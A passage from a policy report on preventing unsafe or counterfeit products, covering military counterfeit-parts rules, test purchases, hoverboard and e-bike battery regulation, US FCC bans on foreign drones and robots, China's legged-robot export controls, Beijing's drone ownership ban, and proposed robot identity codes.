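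GAO set up a fictitious company to see how easily it could buy fakes. According to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), two of three online parts platforms accepted the company as a member, and none contacted its references. GAO ordered 16 military-grade parts from among the cheapest offers. All 16 were suspect or bogus and came from sellers in China. Four had part numbers that had never existed, and GAO received 40 offers for those numbers.

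This doesn't mean that every part on those platforms was fake. For nine of the 16 orders, GAO had asked for parts that couldn't exist, with either an invented part number or a date after production had ended, so an honest seller would have had nothing to offer. The other seven orders were for real but rare parts, and a laboratory judged all of those suspect too. It found new markings over old ones and chips whose metal pins lacked the lead that military standards require.

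### What the purchasing rules changed

Congress responded with Section 818 of the 2012 defence authorization act, *Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, whose definition of counterfeits includes used parts sold as new. The law and the contract clauses that followed in 2014 require large contractors to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits, report suspected ones to GIDEP within 60 days, and pass these duties to their subcontractors. Contractors generally cannot bill the government for replacing a counterfeit part. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) describes a narrow exception for contractors that have an approved detection system and report promptly.

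Section 818 also directs buyers to use original makers, their authorized dealers or other trusted suppliers where they can, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012). The rule is well aimed, because independent distributors, which have no agreement with the original maker, made up 88% of the suppliers named in GIDEP's counterfeit reports from 2011 to 2015.

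The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, keeps two lists of approved chip distributors, with 39 and 20 names. It audits the listed companies and tests chips it has to buy elsewhere. The agency also puts a plant-based marking on about 85,000 high-risk chips a year, after inspecting each one and checking its paperwork. Staff can later scan the marking to find the supplier and production batch.

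Many small suppliers fall outside the rules. The clauses generally apply only to contractors with at least $50 million in government contracts, and they exclude contracts reserved for small businesses. A small supplier must follow them if it sells to a covered contractor, but not if it sells only to other companies. Two contractors told GAO that many suppliers exempt for this reason are just as risky. This gap lowers c in the reach formula.

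### Whether fewer fakes reached the military

Suspected counterfeit reports in GIDEP fell by 84% between fiscal 2011 and 2015. That looks like a success until the reports are split by who sent them:

| Who reported | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test laboratories and independent distributors | 224 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Everyone else | 37 | 111 | 36 | 34 | 29 |
| Total | 261 | 126 | 52 | 44 | 43 |

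Almost all of the fall is in the first row. In early fiscal 2011 GIDEP briefly let companies report a fake without naming the supplier, and defence officials said this temporarily increased reporting, mostly from distributors. Reports from everyone else fell only from 37 to 29, after a jump in 2012, when attention from Congress prompted contractors to search their stock.

Many counterfeits were never reported to GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency filed nine counterfeit reports in five years because it waited for criminal investigations to finish, which can take five to seven years. Another military database held 268 reports of suspected counterfeits, and GAO could clearly match only 10 of them to reports in GIDEP. Some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them if a suspect part turned out to be genuine, even though Section 818 protects companies that report after making a reasonable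 effort to check. ERAI, a private company that accepts anonymous reports, received more than 4,000 over the same period, though its figures include the commercial market.

Contractors told GAO that they were seeing fewer fakes, partly because they had become stricter about which distributors they used. This is plausible and is the best evidence for the rules. But companies have a reason to describe their systems favourably when the government is about to assess them. In addition, at least three of the seven contractors GAO interviewed had such systems before the clauses required them.

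More recent figures are also inconclusive. ERAI recorded 768 suspect or faulty parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 for 2025, down 29% from 2024. The drop is only 7.4% if the 2024 total excludes one batch of 248 parts from the US government. These totals depend on who chooses to report, and equipment makers submitted less than 1% of the 2025 reports.

Akhoundov also found that 24% of the suspected counterfeits had passed an electrical test, while 12% had failed one. A recycled chip can work when tested and fail months later. The same could be true of a robot's brake or force sensor, so an inspector who only switches the robot on and watches it walk would miss the problem.

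In May 2026, Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the Department of Defense how many contractors had broken the 60-day reporting rule (Grassley, 2026). Congress had passed the rule more than 14 years earlier, so the fact that he had to ask suggests that enforcement has not been very visible. The department could learn much more by repeating GAO's test purchases every year, from approved suppliers and on the open market.

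### The seller who ignored eight years of warnings

Onur Aksoy sold fake Cisco network equipment through at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts. The equipment had an estimated retail value of more than $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2022). The businesses took in over $100 million, roughly a tenth of that, because fakes sell for far less than genuine equipment.

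According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), suppliers in China and Hong Kong sent one buyer tens of thousands of low-quality, modified devices with counterfeit Cisco labels, boxes and documents. Many were older Cisco models that counterfeiters had altered to look like newer, more expensive ones. The counterfeiters also loaded pirated software and added components that defeated Cisco's checks for genuine hardware. A robot maker that relies on a similar check to keep its software off clones should expect someone to sell a part that bypasses it.

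Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding that he stop, and his lawyer answered some of them with forged documents. Between 2014 and 2022, customs officers seized about 180 shipments on their way to his companies. Aksoy responded to some of the seizures under a false name and kept ordering. Agents searched his warehouse in July 2021 and took 1,156 devices, but prosecutors did not charge him until 2022.

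In May 2024 a judge sentenced the leader of a scheme to sell counterfeit Cisco networking equipment to six and a half years in prison. He also agreed to pay Cisco $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024). By then the equipment was in hospitals, schools and classified information systems, and the Navy, Air Force and Army had used it in combat operations, according to CRN's *Cisco Fraudster Must Pay $100M, Serve Jail Time*. Some of it supported fighter jets, a Justice Department official said in Channel Futures' *Fake Cisco Equipment Trafficker Gets Prison Sentence, Must Pay $100 Million*.

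The 180 seizures averaged fewer than two a month, which a business of this size could treat as an ordinary cost. Prosecution stopped him, but only eight years after the first letter, even though Cisco had a famous brand, investigators and a direct financial interest in the case.

### What test purchases found

Ordinary shoppers have less protection than military buyers. In an investigation published in 2018, GAO bought 47 items from outside sellers on five online platforms and sent them to the brand owners for checking. Twenty were counterfeit, or 43%, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Customs Needs To Share More Info on Counterfeits With Online Retailers* (2018). The results by product in GAO's *Intellectual Property* are more informative than the total:

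| Product | Items bought | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Decay cosmetics | 13 | 13 |
| Yeti travel mugs | 9 | 6 |
| Phone chargers with a UL safety mark | 10 | 1 |
| Nike Air Jordan shoes | 15 | 0 |

The 43% figure is therefore weak evidence about electronics. Only one of the ten chargers was fake, and with such a small sample the true share of fakes could be from under 1% to about 45%.

UL, the American company whose mark appears on those chargers, tested 400 counterfeit iPhone adapters (UL, 2016). All but three failed basic safety tests, and twelve were so badly made that they could have electrocuted someone. Gizmodo Australia notes that all 400 carried unauthorized UL marks, so the failure rate of more than 99% applies to known fakes, not to all adapters on sale.

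Together, the two tests suggest that a false safety mark is a strong sign of danger, but that shoppers may not encounter one very often. When they do, they can't tell that it's false by looking. They can check whether a model is certified in UL's public directory, but few people will do that for a charger, and a careful counterfeiter can print a model number that is listed there.

### Why seizure totals don't show the share stopped

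| US fiscal year | Seizures for counterfeiting and similar offences | Retail value if genuine | Average per seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19,522 | $2.4 billion | $123,000 |
| 2024 | 20,516 | $5.5 billion | $268,000 |
| 2025 | 25,079 | $7.4 billion | $295,000 |

The counts come from US customs figures reproduced by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the 2025 value comes from Star Concord's *CBP seizures and penalties climb*. From 2023 to 2024 the number of seizures rose by 5% while their value more than doubled, so the two measures can show very different growth in the same year. The value is based on the price of genuine goods, and the fakes may sell for a tenth of that, as the Aksoy case shows.

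Annual seizures rose from 3,244 in 2000 to 33,810 in 2018, according to ERAI's *Government Responses*. The 2025 figure is about a quarter below the 2018 one, which may be because counterfeiters sent less, customs checked less, or officers concentrated on larger shipments. Most of these seizures, which include handbags and watches, have nothing to do with safety. Customs separately counted 9,166 import-safety seizures in 2025, worth $137.4 million.

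The share of fakes that customs stops depends on how many officers seize and how many they miss, but seizure totals count only the first. Suppose that officers seize 100 fake robots and miss 900 one year, then seize 150 and miss 2,850 the next. Seizures rise by 50%, but the share stopped falls from 10% to 5%.

Customs could estimate what share of counterfeits it stops by inspecting parcels at random. If officers opened 1,000 parcels chosen at random from a million and found 20 fakes, they could estimate that the million contained about 20,000. If their usual targeted checks had caught 500, that would be about 2.5% of the total. Random checks take time that officers could spend on suspicious parcels, so customs has little reason to do them unless someone asks for the estimate. The job is also daunting because more than 1.3 billion low-value packages entered the United States in fiscal 2024.

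### Self-balancing scooters

Self-balancing scooters, usually called hoverboards, are the closest consumer precedent for a cheap robot. They combined motors, sensors and a large battery, and dozens of little-known factories copied the same design. They became a popular Christmas present in 2015, before any safety standard covered them, and then began to catch fire.

Marketplaces acted first. In December 2015 Amazon asked sellers to prove that their scooters were safe and took down many listings, and in January it offered buyers refunds. At about the same time, customs officers in Chicago seized more than 16,000 scooters worth over $6 million. Officers could treat the scooters as counterfeits because they carried batteries or logos with false trademarks, but trademark law would not have covered a dangerous scooter that was accurately labeled.

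The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal product safety agency, dealt with that gap by applying UL 2272, a standard UL had just introduced that tests the battery, charger and motor electronics together. In an open letter on 18 February 2016, the Commission told makers, importers and shops that scooters that didn't meet the standard posed an unreasonable risk of fire, and that it could have them seized at the border or seek a recall. It had received reports of 52 fires in 24 states in the previous eleven weeks. In July, ten companies recalled about 501,000 scooters after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, burning or exploding.

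By December 2015, British trading standards officers had examined over 17,000 scooters at the border and found 88% unsafe, often because of the plug, cable, charger or battery. Officers usually inspect shipments they suspect, so the unsafe share of all scooters was probably lower.

The campaign got unsafe scooters off the main American websites within weeks and gave honest makers a standard to build to. It's hard to tell how many fires UL 2272 prevented, because Amazon acted before the standard was available, news reports frightened buyers away, and the fashion would have faded anyway. The recall also depended on owners hearing about it and giving up their scooters.

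In March 2017 a fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, killed two girls. The Commission later traced it to a LayZ Board and warned the public about the brand in November. There were only a few thousand LayZ Boards, and the July 2016 recall of about half a million scooters hadn't included them. If robot clones are sold under as many names, a recall that covers the ten largest sellers could still miss some of the most dangerous machines.

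UL also pursued fakes itself, running more than 1,200 investigations in 2017 that led to the seizure of 1.5 million items with false UL marks, including some hoverboards (UL, 2018). UL has a strong incentive to do this because a mark that anyone can print would soon be worthless.

### E-bike batteries in New York City

New York's problem was a dangerous product that many people already owned and needed for work. Delivery workers ride electric bicycles for long hours, often with cheap or repaired batteries that they charge at home. From 16 September 2023, the city banned the sale and rental of e-bikes, scooters and batteries not certified to the relevant UL standards. It also banned building batteries from used cells.

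The Fire Department's counts of lithium-ion battery fires, most of them in e-bikes and scooters, are as follows. The totals differ by a few fires between its announcements.

| Year | Fires | Deaths | Deaths per 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

In the first full year of the law, deaths fell by two-thirds but fires rose slightly. Safer batteries should mainly reduce the number of fires, so the fall in deaths is weak evidence that the ban worked. It fits better with people charging batteries outdoors, keeping them away from the front door and getting out faster, as the Fire Department had been urging them to do.

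Chance also contributed to the fall from 18 deaths in 2023 to six. Two fires caused seven of the 18 deaths, one in a Chinatown e-bike shop in June and the other in a Brooklyn house in November. Without them, deaths would have fallen from 11 to six.

Fires more than doubled in 2022, then rose by 22% in 2023 and 3% in 2024. The law may be part of the reason growth slowed, but it can't be the only one, because the slowdown began before September 2023.

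A ban on selling uncertified batteries takes time to change which batteries are in use. If owners replace a third of their batteries each year, two-thirds of those in use after a year will still be old ones, even if every new one is certified. If only 70% of new batteries are certified, certified replacements will make up about 23% of batteries in use after a year, in addition to any old ones that were already certified. A fair test of the law would compare the number of fires per battery in use for certified and uncertified batteries. Burned batteries are often hard to identify, but investigators could at least record the make of the bike.

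City inspectors have visited hundreds of local bike shops. The ban also covers online sales, but the inspectors can't enter a warehouse abroad. Certified bikes and batteries also cost more, and much of that cost fell on delivery workers, who are among the people least able to pay. The city later offered some of them free certified bikes in exchange for their old ones. Unlike a sales ban, this exchange removes dangerous batteries that are already in people's homes.

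### Who had something to lose

| Measure | Who carried most of the burden | What that party could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Military purchasing rules | Large prime contractors | The cost of replacing fakes, and future contracts |
| Letters and seizures in the Aksoy case | Cisco and customs officers | For Cisco, sales and reputation, but Aksoy lost only some stock until his prosecution |
| UL marks on chargers | The buyer, in practice | Health and property, without any easy way to spot a fake |
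| Border seizures | The importer | The shipment and sometimes a fine, though a foreign seller of small parcels risks little |
| Scooter campaign | Marketplaces and importers | Refunds, recall costs and liability |
| New York battery law | Local shops and delivery workers | Fines for shops, and higher costs for workers |

Buyers were the least able to protect themselves from a fake charger, even though they had the most to lose. The burden of screening products did the most good when it fell on a company that chose the supplier and would have to pay for a bad choice. Prime contractors narrowed their list of distributors, and Amazon removed scooters before any law required it. Both actions changed what people bought, but neither case proves that injuries fell as a result.

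Having something to lose can also discourage honesty. A contractor that finds a fake may face a repair bill and an angry supplier, so it has a reason not to look hard. Section 818 partly deals with this by letting contractors recover the cost only if they report the fake promptly. A robot rule could similarly reduce the penalty for an importer that reports a faulty brake before anyone is hurt.

### What marketplaces must do

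Authorities can usually reach a marketplace more easily than they can reach a foreign seller, but the marketplace often doesn't know whether the goods are genuine. In PYMNTS's *Online Marketplaces And The $1.8T Counterfeit Problem*, a GAO director explains that outside sellers can register and list goods that the platform has no sure way to check. Customs officers know more because they see the goods they seize, and GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2018) urges them to share more of that information with the private sector. A platform that learned of a seized shipment could check the same seller's other listings that day.

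The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to collect and verify the identity, bank details and tax number of high-volume sellers. These checks might have linked Aksoy's 25 storefronts years earlier. But a seller counts as high-volume only after 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A company that sold 199 R1 humanoids in a year at $4,900 each would take in $975,100 and still fall below the threshold. The 200-sale minimum makes sense for phone cases, but Congress would need to drop it for robots.

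Responsibility for a product matters more than knowing the seller's name, which doesn't make the product safe. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods that other companies sell through its warehouses, and therefore had to help recall more than 400,000 dangerous items. Amazon challenged the ruling in court in March 2025. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required marketplaces to act within two working days on an authority's order to remove a dangerous consumer product. This partly fills the gap that the Machinery Regulation leaves for robots sold to households.

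Removing a listing protects buyers only after someone has identified the danger. A marketplace could check earlier by refusing to list a walking robot until it found the exact model and seller in the certifying body's database, which is much harder for a seller to forge than a certificate. This would exclude some small, honest makers who can't afford certification, and a determined buyer could still order from the factory's website. The check would mostly protect families who search for the cheapest robot on a familiar site and assume somebody has checked it.

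## Import, export and sales bans on drones and robots

Before any marketplace lists a product, a government can withhold an approval that the product needs for import or sale. The United States has done this to foreign drones and robots through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment.

### How a radio approval became a market gate

Most electronic devices need equipment authorization from the FCC before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The system exists mainly to stop devices from interfering with each other's signals. Depending on the product, the maker either gets a certificate from an approved certification body or declares for itself that the product complies. Neither route includes a test of whether a robot can stop before it hits someone.

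The FCC's Covered List adds a security test by barring new authorizations for communications equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC can't add products on its own, because a 2019 law requires it to follow the agencies' findings. *FCC Implements Categorical Prohibition on All Foreign-Produced UAS and UAS Critical Components* (Goldberg, Cote and colleagues, 2025) notes that the list had previously covered only particular companies, all with ties to China or Russia. In December 2025 the FCC added a whole category of product for the first time.

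This kind of ban needs few inspectors, since officials check one application for each model instead of thousands of parcels. It also works slowly, because a new listing leaves existing FCC authorizations in place, and the maker of an authorized model can normally keep importing it for years.

### The drone listing

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to the list, along with parts designed mainly for drones. The FCC (2025) cited the risk of attacks, spying and data theft, with the 2026 World Cup approaching. It also cited the agencies' belief that reliance on foreign drones was weakening American manufacturers.

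Whether a drone counts as foreign depends on where it is produced. The list includes drones that American companies build in Canada but may not include those that foreign companies build in the United States. DJI and its Chinese rival Autel face a stricter rule because Congress named them in a defence law. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the listing would cover their drones even if the companies moved production to the United States or licensed a design to an American company.

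On 7 January 2026 the FCC narrowed the ban by exempting two groups of products until 1 January 2027: those on a list of drones cleared for military use, and those that count as American under federal purchasing rules. The second group must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of each product's components. Other makers can ask the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security for an individual exemption.

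Makers can also keep sending software fixes to drones that the FCC has already authorized, but that permission ends on the same date, according to Goldberg and colleagues. If it lapsed, a maker might be unable to repair a newly found security flaw in a drone that people could still legally buy and fly. In August, Spain's cybersecurity institute described such a flaw in DJI drones. Officials justify the ban partly by the danger of hacking, so it should at least let makers send security fixes for as long as the drones are in use.

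### What happened to drone sales

According to the Mondaq analysis, the immediate shock was likely to be smaller than the announcement suggested, because shops could keep selling older models. This is hard to check against sales because the American market was already disrupted, so shortages or higher prices in early 2026 could have several causes. DJI left the United States out of the official launch of its Mavic 4 Pro in May 2025, seven months before the listing. Customs officers had been holding some of its shipments since 2024, and tariffs had raised import costs.

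Registration figures don't settle the question either, because the latest ones cover 2025 and the listing came on 22 December of that year. A better test would take one model sold in both the United States and Canada and compare its price and availability in the two countries before and after that date. Researchers could also check how many of the models DJI launches elsewhere reach American shops.

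Even a complete halt to new models would only slowly change which drones are in use. DJI probably made most of the consumer drones Americans already own, and owners can keep flying them and replace worn-out ones with other authorized DJI models while stocks last. The ban therefore does little in its first years to prevent spying or hacking through the foreign drones people already own, and it may leave them with older designs for longer.

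### Rebrands that apply under another name

If the FCC had listed only DJI, a company with a different name could have submitted the same drone. Earlier filings by companies such as SZ Knowact and Fikaxo suggest this was a real risk. A rule based on place of production prevents much of this, because it covers a new drone made in Shenzhen under any brand name. The special rule for DJI and Autel also covers licensed designs, so it could apply to Anzu's drones.

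The checks behind the rule are weaker. In its January guidance, the FCC (2026) requires applicants to certify in good faith that a drone wasn't produced abroad, but it doesn't require specific documents as proof. It can punish a false certification only if it discovers it. Onur Aksoy's lawyer sent Cisco forged documents, so a form that looks honest offers limited protection against a determined seller. The FCC could ask for the factory's address and a parts list with every application, and visit a few factories each year.

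A rebrand that the FCC authorized before the listing can stay on sale. Goldberg and colleagues report that the FCC told DJI and Autel it was revoking their authorizations, and that both companies asked it to reconsider. Revocation would go well beyond the listing, which leaves existing authorizations unaffected according to the FCC's fact sheets, so the report needs confirmation. If the revocations did take effect, DJI's drone could disappear from shops, while the same design, authorized earlier under another company's name, might remain until the FCC established the connection.

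### The robot listing

The FCC confirmed in January that the drone listing didn't cover ground robots. On 28 July 2026, it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list, along with power inverters that connect to a network. In a finding quoted by the FCC (2026), the agencies warned that malign actors could use robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, set out the definition. A robot is on the list if it is foreign-produced and meets all of these conditions:

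- It is a mobile machine that can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at a distance from its operator, by following commands or responding to its sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection.

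The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, so moving the policy to a server doesn't get a robot off the list. The wording clearly covers humanoids and robot dogs, and seems broad enough to include a heavy robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi. It excludes drones, some connected cars, surgical robots, artificial limbs, walking aids and certain fixed robots for industry and medicine. A two-armed robot on a fixed base probably isn't covered either, because it can't move around.

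A robot counts as "foreign-produced" if it fails the 65% test. If an American company assembled a humanoid in Texas with $22,000 of Chinese joints and $18,000 of American parts, domestic parts would make up 45% of the component cost, so the robot would count as foreign. To pass with the same joints, it would need more than about $40,900 of American parts. Japanese or German joints would count against it just as much, because the test doesn't distinguish allies from rivals.

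A maker that fails the test can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval. It has to name every owner with a stake of 5% or more, list each component's country of origin, and identify who owns the designs and who is responsible for software updates. It must also explain why it doesn't manufacture in the United States, submit a dated plan for doing so, and report its progress every quarter. As Allen and colleagues describe the application, it doesn't require any measurement of how hard the robot can hit a person.

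The listing doesn't affect robots that people already own, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorized earlier. It also doesn't stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots, although their own purchasing rules may. Companies can import small batches of unauthorized prototypes for development and testing, as long as they don't sell them.

### What has changed for robots since July

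The Department of War had not approved any robots when Allen and colleagues wrote, shortly after the listing. The FCC had listed internet routers earlier in the year, and the department granted 17 approvals for them in about three months, which suggests that the process can work at a reasonable speed. But a router company with factories in Taiwan may be much easier to approve than a Chinese humanoid maker.

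The listing does not cover factory robots. President Trump has since called imports of them a threat to national security in a proclamation he signed on 28 October, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026).

Four months is too short to judge the effect on sales or safety. Buyers can still get a cheap humanoid if the FCC authorized that model before 28 July. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures cover shipments worldwide, so they can't isolate an American effect. The earliest sign of an effect would be new models that go on sale in Europe and Asia but not in the United States. That could happen sooner than it did with drones, because humanoids are improving so quickly that a two-year-old model is already much less capable than a new one.

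The listings should affect people who build their own robots less, because the robot listing describes complete machines. The drone listing also names motors, batteries and flight controllers designed for drones, so someone who orders drone motors online to build a Berkeley humanoid could be affected by it before they are affected by the robot listing. However, the FCC says that products that never needed authorization still don't need it.

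### Why place of production is a poor test of safety

The FCC's listing can admit a dangerous robot and keep out a safe one, as these invented products show.

| New product | Can it get FCC authorization? | Would its physical safety change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid built in Ohio with 70% American parts and no force limit | Yes, if it meets the radio rules | No |
| Japanese humanoid with a force limit that an outside laboratory has tested | Only with conditional approval | Not by itself |
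| American company's robot dog, assembled in Mexico | Only with conditional approval | Not by itself |
| Foreign humanoid that can't connect to any network | Yes, if it meets the radio rules | No |

The listing is meant to address the risk of someone taking over a device from abroad, as its treatment of humanoids shows most clearly. The definition leaves out a humanoid without a network connection because nobody can take it over remotely from another country, although it can fall on a child just as hard as one with Wi-Fi. Officials never presented the listing as a way to prevent such accidents, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not doing so. But it would be a mistake to count it as a safety measure when deciding whether the country needs one.

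Supporters of bans have a serious argument about hacking, since researchers have already found undisclosed data transfers and shared login credentials in Unitree's humanoids. A security test before sale might catch those faults, but it would reveal little about the software the maker sends a month later. If a government can pressure the company that controls the updates, an update could make every robot of a model dangerous at once, even if the model had passed every test.

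This argument justifies making companies disclose who controls a robot's updates, as the application for conditional approval requires. It is a weaker reason to consider where the gearboxes were made. An American model whose robots all share one password would be just as easy to hack, and the listing doesn't require its maker to fix that. The listing also does nothing about the connected Chinese robots already in American homes and laboratories, which an attacker could use today. A rule requiring a separate key for each robot, outside security tests and American control of updates would deal with more of the danger, and could apply to robots from every country.

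The argument about dependence is that a country that buys nearly all its robot joints from one foreign supplier can lose access to them in a trade dispute, however well they are made. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the joint motors and related parts for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average from elsewhere. Domestic factories could reduce the risk of losing supply, but they take years to build, and in the meantime American laboratories and start-ups have fewer robots to choose from. Supporters of the argument gained a new example on 30 November, when China announced its own export controls.

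### China's export licences

From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce to export certain legged robots, joints, software and know-how. A robot is covered if it meets any one of seven conditions in the ministry's notice, which appears in full in Xinhua's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026).

| Condition | Legged robot | Robot with wheels on its legs |
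|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | The same |
| Stable operation in extreme temperatures | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | The same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | The same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

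A robot dog that weighs much less than 80 kilograms, such as Unitree's Go2, therefore still needs a licence if it meets any of the other conditions. The communications condition is the least clear. If an ordinary Wi-Fi link counted, almost every robot dog would need a licence and the other limits would be pointless, so the ministry probably means dedicated radio sets.

The notice leaves out robots with one or two legs, unless they can be joined into a machine that the notice does control. Early news reports were confusing on this point. Bloomberg, as quoted in Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026), said that the rules could cover humanoids, and CNBC pointed out that Unitree's R1 was far below the weight limit. But a two-legged humanoid would normally be exempt even at 100 kilograms. The notice also leaves out robots that only roll on wheels, because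 it defines a legged robot as one that uses at least one leg to move.

The rule on joints is also narrower than it first appeared. A joint needs a licence only if it is specially designed for one of the controlled robots and produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A joint with 210 newton-metres of torque exceeds both limits if it weighs 2 kilograms, but not if it weighs 3. Joints designed for a two-legged robot shouldn't need a licence under this text, despite some American commentators' worries about Tesla, which buys Chinese parts for its Optimus humanoid. China could widen the rule later.

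The software and technology rules are more relevant to humanoid makers because they apply to all legged robots, including those with two legs. They cover operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. The controlled know-how includes dexterous hands, navigation, motion control, task planning and coordinating groups of robots. The only exemption is for motion-control technology used in basic research.

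These rules could affect copied policies more than the hardware rules do. Chinese companies have published several capable robot models, and a policy made specially for walking robots might count as controlled technology. The notice doesn't mention model weights or specify whether posting a file online is an export. A cautious company might stop publishing until the ministry clarifies this. The rules don't seem to cover policies for fixed-base robot arms.

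Exporters have to mark controlled goods on their customs forms. If a robot falls just short of a limit, the exporter must declare it as uncontrolled and list its exact specifications. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they question the form. These rules can catch a maker that advertises a robot at 19 km/h and later unlocks a higher speed with an update, but only if officers sometimes test the robots themselves.

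China's commerce ministry says the export controls are needed because the robots have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a spokesperson also cites China's non-proliferation duties and promises to approve applications that meet the requirements. Ars Technica suggested that the controls may be a response to recent American restrictions, but Beijing hasn't said so. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2%, though Chinese markets were down generally that day.

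None of the seven conditions measures how safely a robot behaves near people. But weight and speed affect how hard a robot hits, so the controls may keep some of the more dangerous robot dogs from careless buyers abroad. The controls don't affect the cheap humanoids that families are most likely to buy, and Chinese customers can still buy every model.

### Beijing's ban on owning drones

Most import and export rules do not apply to existing machines, but Beijing's drone rules do. TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026) describes Beijing as the only Chinese city to ban ownership. In May 2026 the city stopped sales and made owners register their drones. Since 15 November it has also banned owning, storing or flying a drone, and bringing one or its main components into the municipality, which covers about 16,400 square kilometres, including farmland and villages.

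Authorities can grant exemptions from Beijing's drone ban for flights in fields such as policing, disaster relief, agriculture and research, according to The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026). The city says the ban protects the capital's security. The ban followed a crash in June, when a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest building, killing the pilot and injuring 13 other people. A drone ban would not have prevented that crash. Drew Thompson, a researcher in Singapore quoted in New Vision's *Beijing bans drones in the capital, citing security* (2026), thinks the Communist Party wants absolute security in the capital and worries that drones could be used for spying as well as for attacks.

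The city made compliance fairly easy. Owners could ship a drone out of Beijing for free, recycle it for 200 yuan (about $30), or sell it at an approved shop. The government added 30% to the sale price, up to 3,000 yuan, until the end of October, and then 15% until the day before the ban. New Vision's *Drone owners rush to offload devices ahead of Beijing ban* (2026) describes police and queues at the shops in September.

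Some owners still lost a lot of money. One man who sold five drones said the rush had pushed prices down by as much as 40%. At that discount, a drone previously worth 1,000 yuan would have brought in 600 yuan, or 780 with the full subsidy, so the subsidy would have covered less than half of the owner's loss on a forced sale.

The queues show that many people obeyed, but not what share of owners did. China had 3.285 million registered drones at the end of 2025. Beijing, with 22 million people, would have had about 50,000 of them if ownership matched the national average, though a rich city with strict flight rules could differ widely from it. Because owners had to register from May, the city could compare its register with the number of drones sold, recycled or shipped away to find how many registered drones remain unaccounted for. This would not show how many owners never registered.

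ifeng's *多人违规携无人机进京被查处，北京警方发布重要提示* (2026) carries a state television report naming three drivers whom police caught with drones at checkpoints on roads into Beijing. All three knew about the rule. On 21 November officers caught two more people who had hidden several drones in a vehicle. Individuals face a fine of 500 to 5,000 yuan and lose the drone, even if they are only passing through Beijing.

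These cases show that police enforce the ban and that some people try to evade it, but not how many succeed. Checkpoints also don't find drones that people already had at home. The ban's main advantage is that almost any drone in the sky is now suspicious, so an officer doesn't need to look up a registration number before acting. A serious attacker could still hide a drone or build one inside the city from ordinary parts, and a fine of about $740 probably wouldn't deter them.

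The same approach would be harder to apply to robots. Police on the street can't see a humanoid working inside a flat, and banning household robots would deprive elderly and disabled people of their help. Beijing also relies on permanent checkpoints on its approach roads, which most cities don't have and wouldn't accept. A narrower ban, for example on privately owned robot dogs at a stadium on match days, would still make any banned machine easy to spot while letting people keep using robots at home.

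## Robot identity codes, registries and liability

China is trying to make robots traceable before they leave the factory. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Each robot would have a unique code that nobody could alter. Xinhua reports that the public can comment from 3 to 9 December. The ministry is consulting on its plan to write the standard, so the final requirements are not yet settled.

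Most of China's proposed ethics standard for humanoid robots, which Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech are helping to draft, concerns privacy and emotional dependence. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, explains that the identity code is meant to help trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. China also plans eight other mandatory standards, and those on data recording, cryptography and whole-machine management may help more with tracing than the ethics standard.

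China's science ministry issued separate guidelines on 30 November that call for robots to carry an obvious marker, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The marker would help passers-by tell robots from people, but it would not identify individual robots.

### What China's codes contain

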